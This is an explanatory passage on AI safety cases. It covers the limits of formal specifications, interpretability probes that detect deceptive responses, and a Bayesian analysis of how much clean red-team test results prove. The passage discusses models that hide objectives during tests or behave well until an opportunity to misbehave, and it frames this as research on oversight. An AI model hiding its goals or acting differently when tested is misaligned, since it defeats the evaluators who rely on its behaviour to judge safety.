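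For some tasks, people can specify the right output. A calculation has one answer, and a developer can require a program to pass certain tests or forbid a model from giving instructions for making nerve gas. But no one can write a formula that defines good medical advice for every patient or a fair summary of every report, and faster computers would not change that. The third condition therefore fails in principle for open-ended tasks, even if researchers could trace every step of the computation.

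A specification for one part of a task also leaves assumptions to check. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) considered a network that draws boxes around pedestrians for a self-driving car. They specified that each box must cover the whole pedestrian. In their example, when they made the network's boxes 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, every box in the training images covered its label, which is the box a person had drawn around the pedestrian. To extend this result to the road, they assumed that whatever holds for the training images also holds in operation.

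Cheng and colleagues call this assumption extremely strong. Taken literally, it covers every property an image can have, including being a training image, so it could be true only if the car never encountered a new image. When they checked the argument with a theorem prover, they found that it also needed the assumption that the labeled boxes surround the actual pedestrians. A box drawn too small would make the network appear safe when it wasn't.

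### Mechanisms in safety arguments

Developers still have to decide whether to release a model, and some researchers want them to use internal evidence in that decision. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes an early framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. It suggests that developers argue that the probability of a catastrophe is below a limit such as 0.1 percent.

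Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument, one of which applies to systems that could cause a catastrophe but supposedly won't. The developer tests the system in many situations, finds that it behaves well, and argues that it will continue to do so after release. They identify two main difficulties with that last step. Conditions may change, for instance because users try harder than the testers did to get around the safeguards. Some inputs may also be too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to occur among millions of users.

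Clymer and colleagues outline two ways to bridge the gap. A developer could argue that the system would cause a catastrophe only if it were deliberately behaving well until it had a good opportunity to misbehave, and then show that it isn't doing this. Or the developer could argue that the system internally represents whether its actions are harmful, and then read that representation. They thought both approaches would probably require fundamental research advances. They discuss interpretability as one source of evidence.

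The case for internal evidence is strongest for claims that something is absent. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides an objective during tests leaves the same record as one that has no such objective. If the hiding always succeeds, more tests of outputs can't distinguish the two. They propose that developers give outside evaluators access to evidence from linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations), activation patching (which swaps activations between runs, as causal scrubbing does), and comparisons of the model before and after training.

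In one study, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones. A probe that catches 95 percent would flag 95 of them, along with about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one flag in 100 would be correct. Among the responses it didn't flag, about one in 200,000 would be deceptive. That is one-twentieth of the original rate, provided the probe works as well on new kinds of deception as it did in the study.

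Seth and Sankarapu themselves call mechanistic interpretability necessary but not yet sufficient. They cite reports that a popular technique for finding features in activations does worse than simple probes on practical tasks. Outside evaluators also usually lack the access to weights and activations that the successful studies required. Lee and colleagues list mechanistic evidence as one of seven kinds of evidence that a safety case can combine, including test results, expert judgment and records of actual use.

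### A weaker inference may be enough

The best reply to these doubts is that a safety case doesn't need a deductive proof. If it only has to show that the risk is below a limit, a class of prompts needn't be perfectly homogeneous, but a pass on one prompt must make failure on related prompts less likely by a known amount.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence ordinary tests provide. Suppose we want to know whether a model produces harmful output on a share p of prompts or on only half that share. If n independent tests find no harm, the odds in favor of the higher rate are multiplied by

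> ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

The table shows the result for 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests) and the number of prompts needed to halve the odds.

| Higher harm rate | 520 clean tests divide the odds by | Clean tests needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 | 138 |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 | 277 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 | about 1,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 | about 13,900 |
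| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 | about 139,000 |

So a modest set of prompts provides strong evidence about common harms but almost none about very rare ones. Kaur concludes that when harms are rare enough, developers should look for other evidence instead of asking for bigger sets of prompts. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If a model detects that it is being tested and follows a single policy of behaving well, 100,000 clean results may provide little more evidence than one.

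Kaur extends the formula to any method of provoking harmful output. If a method succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, each failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, but a method that succeeds against 90 percent of both provides no evidence. Kaur suggests that the same approach could in principle measure any kind of evidence in a safety case, though the paper does not work it out for internal evidence. For the probe in the example above, the absence of a flag divides the odds that a response is deceptive by about 20. That figure applies to a single response, so it isn't comparable with those in the table, which concern the model's overall rate of harm.

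Knowledge of mechanisms could similarly strengthen the inference from one prompt to another. Suppose a company groups customers' questions by the mechanism its model uses to answer them. In 90 percent of earlier groups, the model answered every question correctly, and in 8 percent it answered every question wrongly. The remaining 2 percent were mixed, with one wrong answer in ten. Before any test, the chance of a wrong answer to a question from a new group is 8.2 percent. One correct answer shows that the group isn't entirely wrong, and the chance that the next answer is wrong falls to about 0.2 percent. If the outcomes within a group were unrelated, the first answer wouldn't change the estimate for the next.

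This inference is useful even though the classes are imperfect, and Huang and colleagues' predictions for altered prompts show that information about mechanisms can improve such estimates in practice. But the result depends on the figures of 90, 8 and 2 percent, which the company can get only from groups that resemble the new one. The company may have no data from similar groups for a new ability or a harm that has never occurred.

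The estimate also assumes that customers' questions resemble the tested ones. If the mixed groups contained one wrong answer in 10,000 instead of one in ten, the chance that the group is mixed would still be about 2 percent after 50 correct answers, because a mixed group would almost certainly have passed too. The risk of a wrong answer to an ordinary question would be only about two in a million, but a user who wants the model to fail could keep searching until they found a question it gets wrong.
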